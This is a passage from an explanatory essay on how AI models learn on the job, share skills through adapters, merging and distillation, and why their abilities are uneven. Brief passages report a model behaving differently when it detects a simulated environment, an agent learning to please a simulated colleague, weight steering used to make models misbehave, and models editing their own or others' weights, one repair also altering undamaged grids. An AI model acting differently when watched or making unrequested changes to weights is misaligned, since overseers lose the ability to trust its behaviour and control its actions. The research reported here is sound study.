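*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service," is closer to a deployed agent because it learns from a series of tasks that it attempts once each. It stores each attempt with its reward. While the agent continues to work, a training program repeatedly draws stored attempts at random, uses them to update an adapter and loads the new adapter into the running model. The program discards an attempt after a set number of updates, because old attempts come from an outdated version of the agent. With one standard reinforcement learning method, results improved as the program kept attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Self-distillation could use attempts for 50 updates.

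The agent, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, had to obey a complicated set of rules while another model, acting as a user, tried to persuade it to break them. The simulated user adapted as the agent improved. Fallah and colleagues used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and tested the agent after each group.

| Method | Success on later groups | Loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
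|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | | 27.2% |
| Past examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

One employer could plausibly supply a hundred scenarios, so this is the best evidence here that weight updates don't always need millions of users. But a program judged every attempt, which few offices could arrange. The losses were measured only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they don't show whether the agent became worse at programming. The comparison with in-context learning is also weak, because past examples made this small model perform worse than it did at the start, whereas strong models gained a lot from such records in Learn2Play Bench.

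### Changing only some of the weights

Lin and colleagues reduce forgetting by changing very few weights, much like the third weight in the example about billing and tax. Their 1.3-billion-weight model has a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots. The training program looks for slots that the new material uses often and other text uses rarely:

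score = share of the new batch's lookups that went to the slot × ln[(number of background batches + 1) ÷ (number of those that used the slot + 1)]

Suppose a slot receives 1 percent of the lookups for a new fact and appears in 9 of 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1,001/10), or 0.046. A slot that receives 3 percent of the lookups but appears in 999 background batches scores only 0.00003. This second slot probably has a general use, such as helping with grammar, so changing it would be risky. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else fixed.

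The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then measured how far its score on a separate set of factual questions had dropped:

| What training changed | Drop on other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| An adapter | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

With every method, settings that taught the model more usually also made it forget more. Most existing models also have no memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to pretrained models and reports that they learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on school math problems. Both papers focus on factual questions, and a skill such as recognizing macrophages may not fit into a few hundred memory slots.

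*Nested Learning* (2025) instead replaces a layer's single block of weights with a chain of blocks, each of which updates at its own interval. One block might change every 100 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every million. If new material overwrites something in the fast block, the slower blocks still have it, and in some versions of the design, training can pass it back to the fast one. This seems a good way to preserve knowledge through a short run of unrelated material. After a year on one job, though, even the slow block would have trained on a lot of new material, so the design alone doesn't guarantee that old knowledge lasts.

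*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a separate phase to Hope, a model built on this design. During this phase, on-policy self-distillation moves recent memories into more lasting weights. Hope learned new categories in sequence better than several alternatives, including a method that penalizes changes to weights that matter for old tasks, but sorting items into categories is much narrower than doing a job.

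With test-time training, a model changes some of its weights while it processes its input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that can look back only a limited distance. As it reads a long document, it trains on predicting the next token, which compresses the document into its weights. Earlier training prepares its starting weights for this quick learning. At 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model that looks back at the whole text, and its time per token doesn't grow with the length. *Nested Learning* classes this as a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge disappears when the context does and isn't available in later sessions.

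### Rehearsal in a simulated workplace

Patel speculates that a model could also make up for scarce experience by building a simulation of its workplace and practicing there, which he calls dreaming. At the end of a session, a user would start a long training run instead of asking for a summary. The model would write practice tasks from what it had seen, try different approaches and update its weights based on what worked. EfficientZero and Dreamer 4 already practice in learned models of games, but Patel admits that a company is much harder to simulate.

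An agent could copy Ana's codebase, introduce a bug in the billing module, and practice finding and repairing it, using the company's tests to check the repair. It would have more trouble simulating the colleague who rejects the repair because it will confuse an important customer. Cursor's engineers similarly say that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user. An agent that practiced with a badly simulated colleague could learn to please the simulation rather than the real person. That error would then be in its weights, where it would be harder to correct than an error in a note.

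Patel's forecast for late 2027 combines several of these methods. An agent works with someone for a week, and if it gets a thumbs up, the model distills the week into its weights, perhaps with some simulated practice. A single rating is very coarse feedback on a week's work, since a successful week may include bad habits that self-distillation would preserve along with the good ones.

### In use by late 2026

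Cursor's Tab and Composer are the clearest cases of deployed models whose weights keep changing in response to use. Developers also use on-policy distillation commercially, but before release. Jiang and colleagues list Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 among the models trained this way, typically with a separate model as the teacher.

The other methods are still at the research stage. CLaaS is a prototype tested on one task, and the experiments on self-distillation and sparse memory used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Simulated rehearsal of a workplace is only a proposal.

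Cost and safety may explain some of the delay. Cursor tests one new version every five hours. A company that updated a separate model daily for each of 1,000 customers would have to run 1,000 sets of tests a day, or risk giving some customers a model that had forgotten something important.

### Does learning have to be continuous?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the idea of a separate training stage. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience.

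Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it. An approximation that works in one place and period will work less well in another, so the agent has to keep correcting it. Simulated training can't remove this need, because the simulator is an approximation too. They consider synthetic data "a big mistake."

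Cursor's experience partly supports them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in the two. Training on real sessions avoids that problem.

The argument for periodic retraining assumes, as AI companies are betting, that broad training before release and learning in context will together be enough for most jobs. Developers can then release new weights every few months, as most already do. They can mix old material with new to limit forgetting, and test the result before anyone relies on it. With a release every three months, it would take about six weeks on average for a new fact to enter the weights, and the model could use written notes until then.

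The big world hypothesis implies that a fixed model will go out of date, but it doesn't settle how often to update it. Composer itself is retrained every five hours. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. The experiments described here used other methods, and the ones that tested old abilities still found losses, though some were tiny. Until someone demonstrates such a cure on a large language model, less frequent updates with thorough testing seem the safer choice.

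For someone in Ana's position, where the training data comes from may matter more than how often the model is updated. The agent won't learn why her company's billing module has two versions from a general release every three months or a shared model that changes every five hours. It might learn this through an adapter trained once a month on the company's own work, if a month of that work provides enough data for the training method.

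## Copying a trained skill from one system to another

If Ana's company trains an adapter on its own work, it can give that adapter to a second agent the same afternoon, whereas Ana's successor will spend months learning what she knew about the billing module. But AI skills don't always copy so easily. It depends on whether whoever is copying the skill has the model's weights or only its outputs, and on how similar the receiving model is.

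### Copying all the weights

Anyone who copies a model's complete weights gets all of the skill stored in them. Olmo's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so a connection that moves a gigabyte a second copies them in about a minute. An agent's notes and stored episodes are separate files, and a copy of an agent that depends on them will do worse without them.

Patel points out that copying also removes much of the risk of hiring. Employers have trouble telling which applicants are good, and a bad choice is expensive, but they can test a model once and then run many instances of it. He adds that a few people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in office work, while all copies of a model are about equally capable. If a model ever matches a top performer, a company can run as many copies of it as it can afford. The copies will also share the same weaknesses,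 so a hundred of them could review the same code and all miss the same bug.

The copy does have to be accurate. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and overwrote eight rows in one grid of its weights with strong random noise. The original solved 58.5 percent of a set of math problems, and the damaged copy solved none. Weaker noise didn't break the model, so small rounding errors are much less of a worry.

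### Moving an adapter

An adapter is smaller than the model because it describes a change to each grid of weights in compressed form. If W is one of the base model's grids, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + B × A,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The narrow dimension is the adapter's rank. A grid of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 needs 32 × (5,000 + 5,000) = 320,000 numbers to change it, or 1.3 percent as many. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a published example, BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that prepares the model Qwen3.6-27B for programming and tool use.

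Two copies of the same base model have the same weights W, so adding the same adapter update B × A gives them identical weights and the whole skill carries over. For example, any other copy of the small Qwen model used in the CLaaS experiment could load the self-distilled adapter and reach the same 75.2 percent success rate.

Copying a skill also copies any damage that came with it. Every copy that loaded Lin and colleagues' trivia adapter would have the same 71 percent drop on other questions. A copy's owner could undo the change by subtracting B × A from the weights, which nobody can do with a bad habit that Ana picked up from a colleague.

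### When the base models differ

The addition is only possible if the second model's grids have the same dimensions. Even then, it may do nothing useful, because a network's internal units have no fixed order. An engineer could swap two units, along with all their connections, without changing the network's answers. Two models from separate training runs can therefore store similar abilities in different places.

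The tiny model that estimated how many tests a code change needs shows the problem. Its weights were 9 for changes that affect billing and 1 for changes that affect tax. Suppose the company becomes stricter about tax and fine-tuning raises the tax weight to 4. The difference between the new and old weights is (0, 3). Now suppose another company's model stores the original weights in the opposite order, as (1, 9), with tax first. Adding (0, 3) gives (1, 12). The tax estimate hasn't changed, and the billing estimate, which was right, is now too high by 3.

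Reversing the difference to (3, 0) before adding it would fix this. But in a large model, someone would have to match thousands of units in every layer, and many may have no exact counterpart. Transfer should be easier between successive versions of one model if the developer continued training from the old weights, because the units then mostly stay in place. The developer would still have to test how much of the skill survived.

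A more dependable method is to keep the training examples, which work with any model that can read them, and use them to train a new adapter on the new model. This requires another training run, but the company doesn't have to collect the examples again.

### Adding and merging skills

A company might also have two versions of one base model, fine-tuned for different skills, and want a single model with both. The simplest approach is to subtract the base weights from each version and add both differences back to the base:

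merged weights = base weights + λ × (difference 1 + difference 2)

A task vector is the change in a model's weights from training on a task, and the number λ (lambda) sets how strongly to apply it. *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023) reports that adding several task vectors to a pretrained model improved it on the corresponding tasks. Subtracting one made an image classifier much worse at the chosen task, with little loss on a general test.

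Merging fails when the two skills need different things from the same weights, which engineers call interference. Here is an invented example with four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Change from training on code | +4 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Change from training on contracts | 0 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Merged with λ = 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
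| Merged with λ = ½ | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

The two changes to weight 3 cancel out, so both skills lose whatever depended on them. Both versions learned the same thing in weight 4, perhaps how to follow instructions, so adding the changes counts it twice. Setting λ to ½ corrects weight 4 but applies only half of the change that each skill needs in weights 1 and 2, so no single value of λ works for all four weights.

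Some methods avoid part of the problem. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, then subtracts one change from the other. This cancels anything both copies learned, like the shared +1 in weight 4. The paper uses this to make models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and to make them misbehave. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's skill in math with its skill in another language, without math examples in that language. It exchanges layers between models instead of adding two changes to the same weights. This should work best when the two skills depend mostly on different layers.

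The repair of the damaged Qwen model shows that even tiny unneeded changes can do a lot of harm. Fan and colleagues gave the undamaged model tools to examine the damaged copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. It found the noisy grid and capped its largest values. That change alone raised the copy's score from zero to 55.0 percent, or 94 percent of the original score. But the model had also capped values in 19 undamaged grids. With all 20 changes, the copy scored 33.0 percent, or 56 percent of the original score. The whole repair had altered only 0.013 percent of the weights in those 20 grids.

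Olmo's developers had an easier case when they averaged the weights from two midtraining runs. Both runs started from the same weights and used similar kinds of training material, so their changes were unlikely to conflict. Merging models trained for very different skills, such as tax advice and poetry, is riskier.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

In distillation, a student model can learn from a teacher model's written answers alone. It therefore doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, and the two models can have different sizes and designs.

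In the experiment on pretraining with limited text, a student model one eighth the size of a group of models kept 83 percent of the benefit of combining them. That figure is for general text prediction, and a particular skill could transfer better or worse. Imitation can also make a model worse. A development version of Olmo got worse after further training on a stronger model's answers. A student can't learn what the teacher never shows, such as private reasoning or skills that none of the developer's questions call for.

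Copying a skill from a model's answers is cheap compared with producing the original skill. If a teacher model wrote one 10,000-token answer for each of the 105,000 prompts in Olmo's reinforcement learning, it would produce about a billion tokens, which would cost about $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A developer would also need to pay for training and discard wrong answers, but the total would still be a small fraction of what companies pay experts to write examples.

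In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. He takes this as a sign that data drives most progress. Rivals can collect data from a company's public service, but they can't see its training settings or design tricks, so he argues that catching up would be harder if those mattered most.

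But design tricks can spread in other ways. In his December 2025 essay, Patel suggested that talent poaching, rumors and reverse engineering might explain why no company stays ahead for long. Firms that recruit experts can sell similar examples to several AI companies, so two models may have the same skill because both developers bought them. A company that copied nothing might also stay four months behind a rival if it started later and worked at the same speed.

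The lag is therefore good evidence that no company keeps a widely useful skill to itself for long, and weaker evidence that distillation is the reason. It provides very little evidence about local skills, which depend on details such as why one company's billing module has two versions. Nobody is trying to catch up with another model on those skills, and no public ranking would show which model was ahead.

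### What GPT-6 Astra changed

In November 2026 news spread that GPT-6 Astra had edited another model's weights directly, with none of the usual training. The claim comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) places them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and dates the post to November 2. The edited model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 800 million weights. Astra changed 131,072 of them, or 0.016 percent, according to the Russian-language article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), which also gives results on three tests:

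| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition-style math problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school math problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. Qwen tended to repeat the same piece of reasoning until it reached the length limit. Before the edit it finished only 7 percent of its answers, about the same as the share it got right. Afterward it finished 66.9 percent and got 48.1 percent right, which is 72 percent of the finished answers if every cut-off answer counts as wrong. So its accuracy on finished answers doesn't seem to have risen. It finished many more of them, probably including harder ones.

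As Fan and colleagues describe it, Astra traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal numbers and removed that direction from two layers. A direction here is a particular combination of numbers that tend to rise and fall together. For example, suppose a layer produces the two numbers (5, 5), and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount in that direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the unwanted direction. The corresponding change to the layer's weights is

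new W = W − u × (uᵀW),

where u is the direction, as a column of numbers with length 1, and uᵀ is the same numbers written as a row.

This looks much more like releasing an existing skill than adding one. The same edit improved instruction following, which has little to do with algebra but also suffers when a model never finishes its answer. Astra then tried to make another small model, Gemma 3 270M, better at math and got no significant gain. Gemma rarely looped, and its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a small edit could remove. Astra is also far better at math than the edited Qwen model, so Astra's knowledge of math evidently didn't pass into Qwen.

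The repair of the damaged 27-billion-weight model fits this explanation too. Capping a few extreme values couldn't have taught it math, yet most of its math ability returned. The repaired copy also recovered 83 percent of the original's accuracy on image tests, although the model that repaired it had used only text problems.

Astra's successful editing session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people made such edits. In another part of the project, Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the board game Go. This comes closer to putting a new skill directly into weights, but the network was very small.

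In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues had the 27-billion-weight Qwen model edit its own weights. The best edit adjusted one timing setting in many layers and raised the model's accuracy on new math problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Again, fewer answers hit the length limit. The researchers emphasize that the model in use improved over eight sessions and never got worse, but it submitted edits in only three of them, with gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. Three different gains in random order would come out in increasing order one time in six. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. The Rio Times, which has an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication by November 26.

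These edits also show why a change to one model is hard to reuse in another. The Qwen models with 0.8 billion and 27 billion weights are from the same family, and both tended to loop. Astra fixed the smaller one by editing layers 15 and 19. The larger one improved a little after a change to layer 8, and more after the change to the timing setting. The method of looking for the cause could be reused on another model, but that model would need its own edit.

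### People have to teach

Nobody can copy the strengths of the connections in Ana's brain, so she has to explain what she knows, demonstrate it or let a colleague watch her work. Teaching each new colleague takes some of her time and much more of his. She will also leave out things she doesn't realize she knows.

AI can help beginners learn faster by passing on experienced workers' habits. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, including those of the company's best workers. With it, workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners and less skilled workers improved the most, while the most experienced workers got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.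 Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months who didn't.

This is distillation in two steps, from experts to a model and from the model to novices. The first step resembles training a student on a teacher's answers, and the employer can run it once for everybody. In the second step, each worker still has to read the suggestions and decide whether to use them. Some workers did learn, as shown by their performance staying higher during outages of the assistant. The small gains among top workers make sense, since the assistant mostly passed on what they already did. They also had little reason to welcome it, because their conversations helped train a tool that reduced their advantage over newer colleagues.

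### When a skill pays for itself

Cheap copying makes a large training cost affordable if enough people need the skill. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a model for a task that people do for $50 and the model does for $5. Each task saves $45, so the number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

$10,000,000 ÷ ($50 − $5) ≈ 222,000.

This is a modest number for a common task. A thousand companies that each need the task done once every working day would reach it in less than a year, but a single lab that does the task 500 times a year would need 444 years. To recover its money within one year, the lab would have to train the skill for less than 500 × $45 = $22,500.

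The calculation assumes that the model never fails and that nobody checks its work. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, checking costs $10 a task, and a person redoes the failures for $50 each, the average cost is

$5 + $10 + 0.2 × $50 = $25.

The saving drops to $25, and the company needs 400,000 tasks to break even. Competition makes it harder for a developer that sells the skill to recover its $10 million. If rivals can copy the skill in four months and push the price down to the running cost, the developer has about 83 working days to do so. It would need to sell about 2,700 tasks a day, even if customers paid the full $45 they save on each one.

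Local skills face little competition, though the company may need to retrain them when it changes base models. If an automated system could train an adapter for $1,000, even the single lab would recover the cost after 23 tasks.

### Would pooled learning amount to superintelligence?

Copying might matter most if agents could learn on the job and combine their lessons. In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that such an AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might quickly become a superintelligence (roughly, an AI far more capable than the best people at almost all mental work) without any further improvement in algorithms. In his December essay, he describes billions of humanlike intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings." He also cites AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialized agents could learn on the job and then return their lessons to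 a central model, which would learn from all of them by distillation.

The argument has five premises:

1. Each agent learns lasting lessons from its job.
2. Employers let those lessons leave the company.
3. The central model can combine them without losing much.
4. Additional agents keep learning things the others haven't.
5. The combined result is far more capable than the best people, and not just more broadly trained.

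Patel says AI hasn't yet met the condition in the first premise, so the argument is about what would follow if it did. He expects labs to make gradual progress and reach human-level learning in perhaps another five to ten years.

Whether employers would share what their agents learn depends partly on legal and commercial concerns. Cursor already trains one shared model on its users' responses, so some customers accept pooling, at least for code suggestions. A law firm is unlikely to let an agent take lessons from a confidential merger to a central model that also serves the other side. Removing names wouldn't always be enough, because the useful lesson may be the secret itself, such as the lowest price a client will accept. Employers could share general lessons and keep the rest private, but Ana's company would probably keep most of the lessons that make her valuable to it.

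Combining conflicting lessons is a technical problem. If one company indents code by two spaces and another by four, averaging them gives three, which is wrong for both. The central model has to learn both rules, and it needs information about which company it is working for to apply the right one. Separate adapters for each company would preserve both rules, but the agents would not be pooling what they learned.

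Adding up weight changes from many agents would also create interference. Suppose each of the other changes disturbs a given skill by 3 percent of that skill's strength, in a random direction. Random disturbances partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number:

typical disturbance = 3 percent × √(number of other changes)

| Agents whose changes are added | Typical disturbance to each skill |
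|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

With a thousand agents, the noise is about as strong as the skill. Real changes could interfere less if they affected different weights, or more if many of them moved the weights in the same wrong direction. Millidge's version uses distillation instead. This is more promising because the central model can train on examples from all the jobs together and find weights that suit them all. Distillation would take a lot of computation, and somebody would have to decide which agents' lessons were right.

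Patel himself doubts that extra agents will keep adding much. He thinks the first thousand consulting agents would each learn a lot, and the next thousand less. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up in any one agent's job, a thousand agents have a 63 percent chance of meeting it at least once, and five thousand have a 99 percent chance. The millionth agent would mostly add situations so rare that no other agent had met them. A few of those could still be valuable, such as a new type of fraud or an unusual side effect of a drug.

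Even if all of this worked, a model that knew every job wouldn't necessarily be better than the best person at each. A model that combined the lessons of good accountants, lawyers and engineers would know more fields than anyone alive, and it might notice connections between them that specialists miss. In work where results are clear and arrive quickly, it could also surpass the best people by practicing on ten million cases, more than any one person will ever see. In work where nobody knows for years whether a decision was right, adding agents would mostly add opinions, with little evidence to show which are correct. Pooled learning would therefore probably produce superhuman breadth, and superhuman skill in some fields. Patel doesn't supply the further argument needed to show that it would produce superintelligence in general.

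Patel also doesn't expect the first company with this ability to dominate the market, because other labs would soon work out how it was done. But they could copy the method much faster than the experience. The company's best protection would be lessons that never appear in its public product, because rivals couldn't distill them. However, those are mostly lessons from private work, which customers would be least willing to let the company pool.

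## Why AI capabilities are uneven

An AI system's capabilities are uneven if it is very good at some tasks but bad at others that people find no harder. Researchers often call this jaggedness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives examples from freelance work. Current agents can finish in minutes digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, though a skilled professional can do both quickly.

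Low ability and unreliability are different problems. Suppose people find four tasks equally hard, and three invented systems succeed at them this often:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unreliable | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The two systems have the same average, but the unreliable one will probably complete any of the tasks if it gets a few tries, while the uneven one will fail task 4 no matter how often it tries.

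A test score can leave it unclear whether a model is uneven or unreliable. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can pick the right figures out of real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five tries, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so it failed each of the other 37.5 percent at least once. If it failed those questions every time, its average on a single try was 62.5 percent, and the problem is unevenness. If it failed each of them only once, its average was 92.5 percent, and the problem is mostly unreliability.

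People's abilities are also uneven, because they specialize. Ana can program but can't read an X-ray. However, her employer can predict that from her education, and someone who can fix a difficult billing bug can also open the right file. An agent can fail at one part of a job it otherwise does well. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver photorealistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and untextured. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a success into a failure, and that users have trouble predicting when.

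### Human difficulty as the yardstick

The definition measures difficulty by how hard a task is for humans, so unevenness is a mismatch between human and AI learners. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't recognize a cat. This seems strange only because people find recognizing cats easy and long multiplication hard.

The time a task takes a person is a common proxy for its difficulty. Time-horizon analysis summarizes a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured in human hours. This works reasonably well in programming. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. Across such varied work, human hours are of little use in predicting what an AI agent will find hard.

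Tasks could also be ranked by how much practice they allow. If AI systems are strong at tasks they can practice a lot and weak at tasks they can't, their capabilities would look much less uneven in that ranking.

### A profile of late-2026 systems

| Kind of work | Model and date | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level math problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Correct answer | 97.6% |
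| Programming and other command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Completed task | 57.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Partial credit | 72.6% |
| Long professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | Full completion | 45.9% |
| Typical office assignments (GDPval) | GPT-5.4, early 2026 | At least as good as a professional's work | 83% |
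| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% |
| Sorting car parts | Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Successful sorting | 96% |

Most of these percentages can't be compared with each other, because designers choose how hard each test is. A score of 58 percent on very hard programming tasks may reflect more ability than 73 percent on ordinary computer tasks.

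The first three results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the developer tested its own model. Artificial Analysis (2026) independently ran some of the same tests and got a similar 56 percent on Terminal-Bench, but only 68 percent on another programming test, DeepSWE, where OpenAI reported 74.1 percent. OpenAI also reports a result from mathematical research. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower that figure to 186. But the same model scored only 37.1 percent on the biology test GeneBench Pro, so its research ability is also uneven.

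Computer-use scores have risen since September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's own figure of 89.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the model. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries and reports two results for the same runs. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9 percent of the tasks but earned 77.4 percent with partial credit. That is about what one would expect if every task had three independent parts and the model did each part correctly 77.4 percent of the time:

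0.774³ ≈ 46 percent.

An employer who needs finished work should use the lower number, but one who has someone to fix the rest can use the higher number.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closest to measuring unevenness as defined here, because both compare AI with a professional who did the same assignment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) drew on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and the professionals behind the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on 47 percent of tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8 percent, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test* reports a score of 83 percent for GPT-5.4, but it is a weaker source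 than OpenAI itself. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a harder internal version with longer projects, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor.

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed, with a median length of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch succeeded on six projects (2.5 percent). Less than eight months later, Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects. It had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times what the other models got, which may explain some of its lead. Scale Labs' leaderboard includes no newer model, so the best current agents probably score higher.

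The difference between 83 and 15.8 percent is too large to be explained only by the use of different models. The freelance projects include video, architecture, 3D design and audio, and require an agent to operate professional software. Scale Labs analyzed failed projects by earlier agents and found that 45.6 percent had amateurish work and 35.7 percent were incomplete. The agents succeeded mostly at audio effects, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

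Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean AI could replace the people who do this work. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve talking with clients, physical labor, or results that take a long time to judge.

AI's ability to do physical work is just as uneven. The robot result comes from PYMNTS and concerns one repetitive task on Mercedes-Benz production lines. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. A robot can therefore be good at sorting parts but of little use in an unfamiliar kitchen.

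*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found much smoother progress. In more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks, AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But the study included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which excludes most of the work where agents fail badly. A model can also improve at everything without becoming less uneven, for example by gaining five points on every task. Outside text, some jumps have been sudden. On a test of reading sheet music, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

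### Tasks that can be checked and repeated

A learner that needs many attempts will become strong where attempts are quick, cheap and easy to check. A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

time to learn = attempts needed × time per attempt ÷ attempts that can run at once

Suppose a model needs a million attempts to master a type of programming task. If each attempt takes ten minutes and 10,000 run at once, the practice takes about 17 hours. Suppose the same model needs only 10,000 attempts to become good at lawsuits, but each lasts two years and it can find only 100 clients at a time. That practice would take 200 years. A young lawyer who needs only 20 cases, and works on five at once, would take eight years. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same model can be far ahead of people in one field and far behind in another.

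According to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, this kind of practice requires a task to be verifiable, meaning that someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded, and replayable, or "grindable." Replay saves time and makes it clearer what works, because the training program can credit whichever approach usually succeeds from the same starting point. By contrast, nobody can rerun a winning election campaign without its television ads to see whether they mattered.

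Many important tasks meet only one of the conditions:

| | Easy to replay | Hard to replay |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Math problems, code with tests, Atari games | Winning a court case, winning an election, making a profit |
| **Hard to check** | Essays, 3D designs, video editing | Training a new manager, building trust with a client |

Patel's hard cases are mostly in the upper right. He asks what practice environment could teach an AI to match Lyndon Johnson in politics or Elon Musk in running a rocket company. Both outcomes are clear, but each takes months or years and happens once. Trading is a partial exception because a program can practice on old prices, but those prices don't react to its trades, and what worked one year may fail the next.

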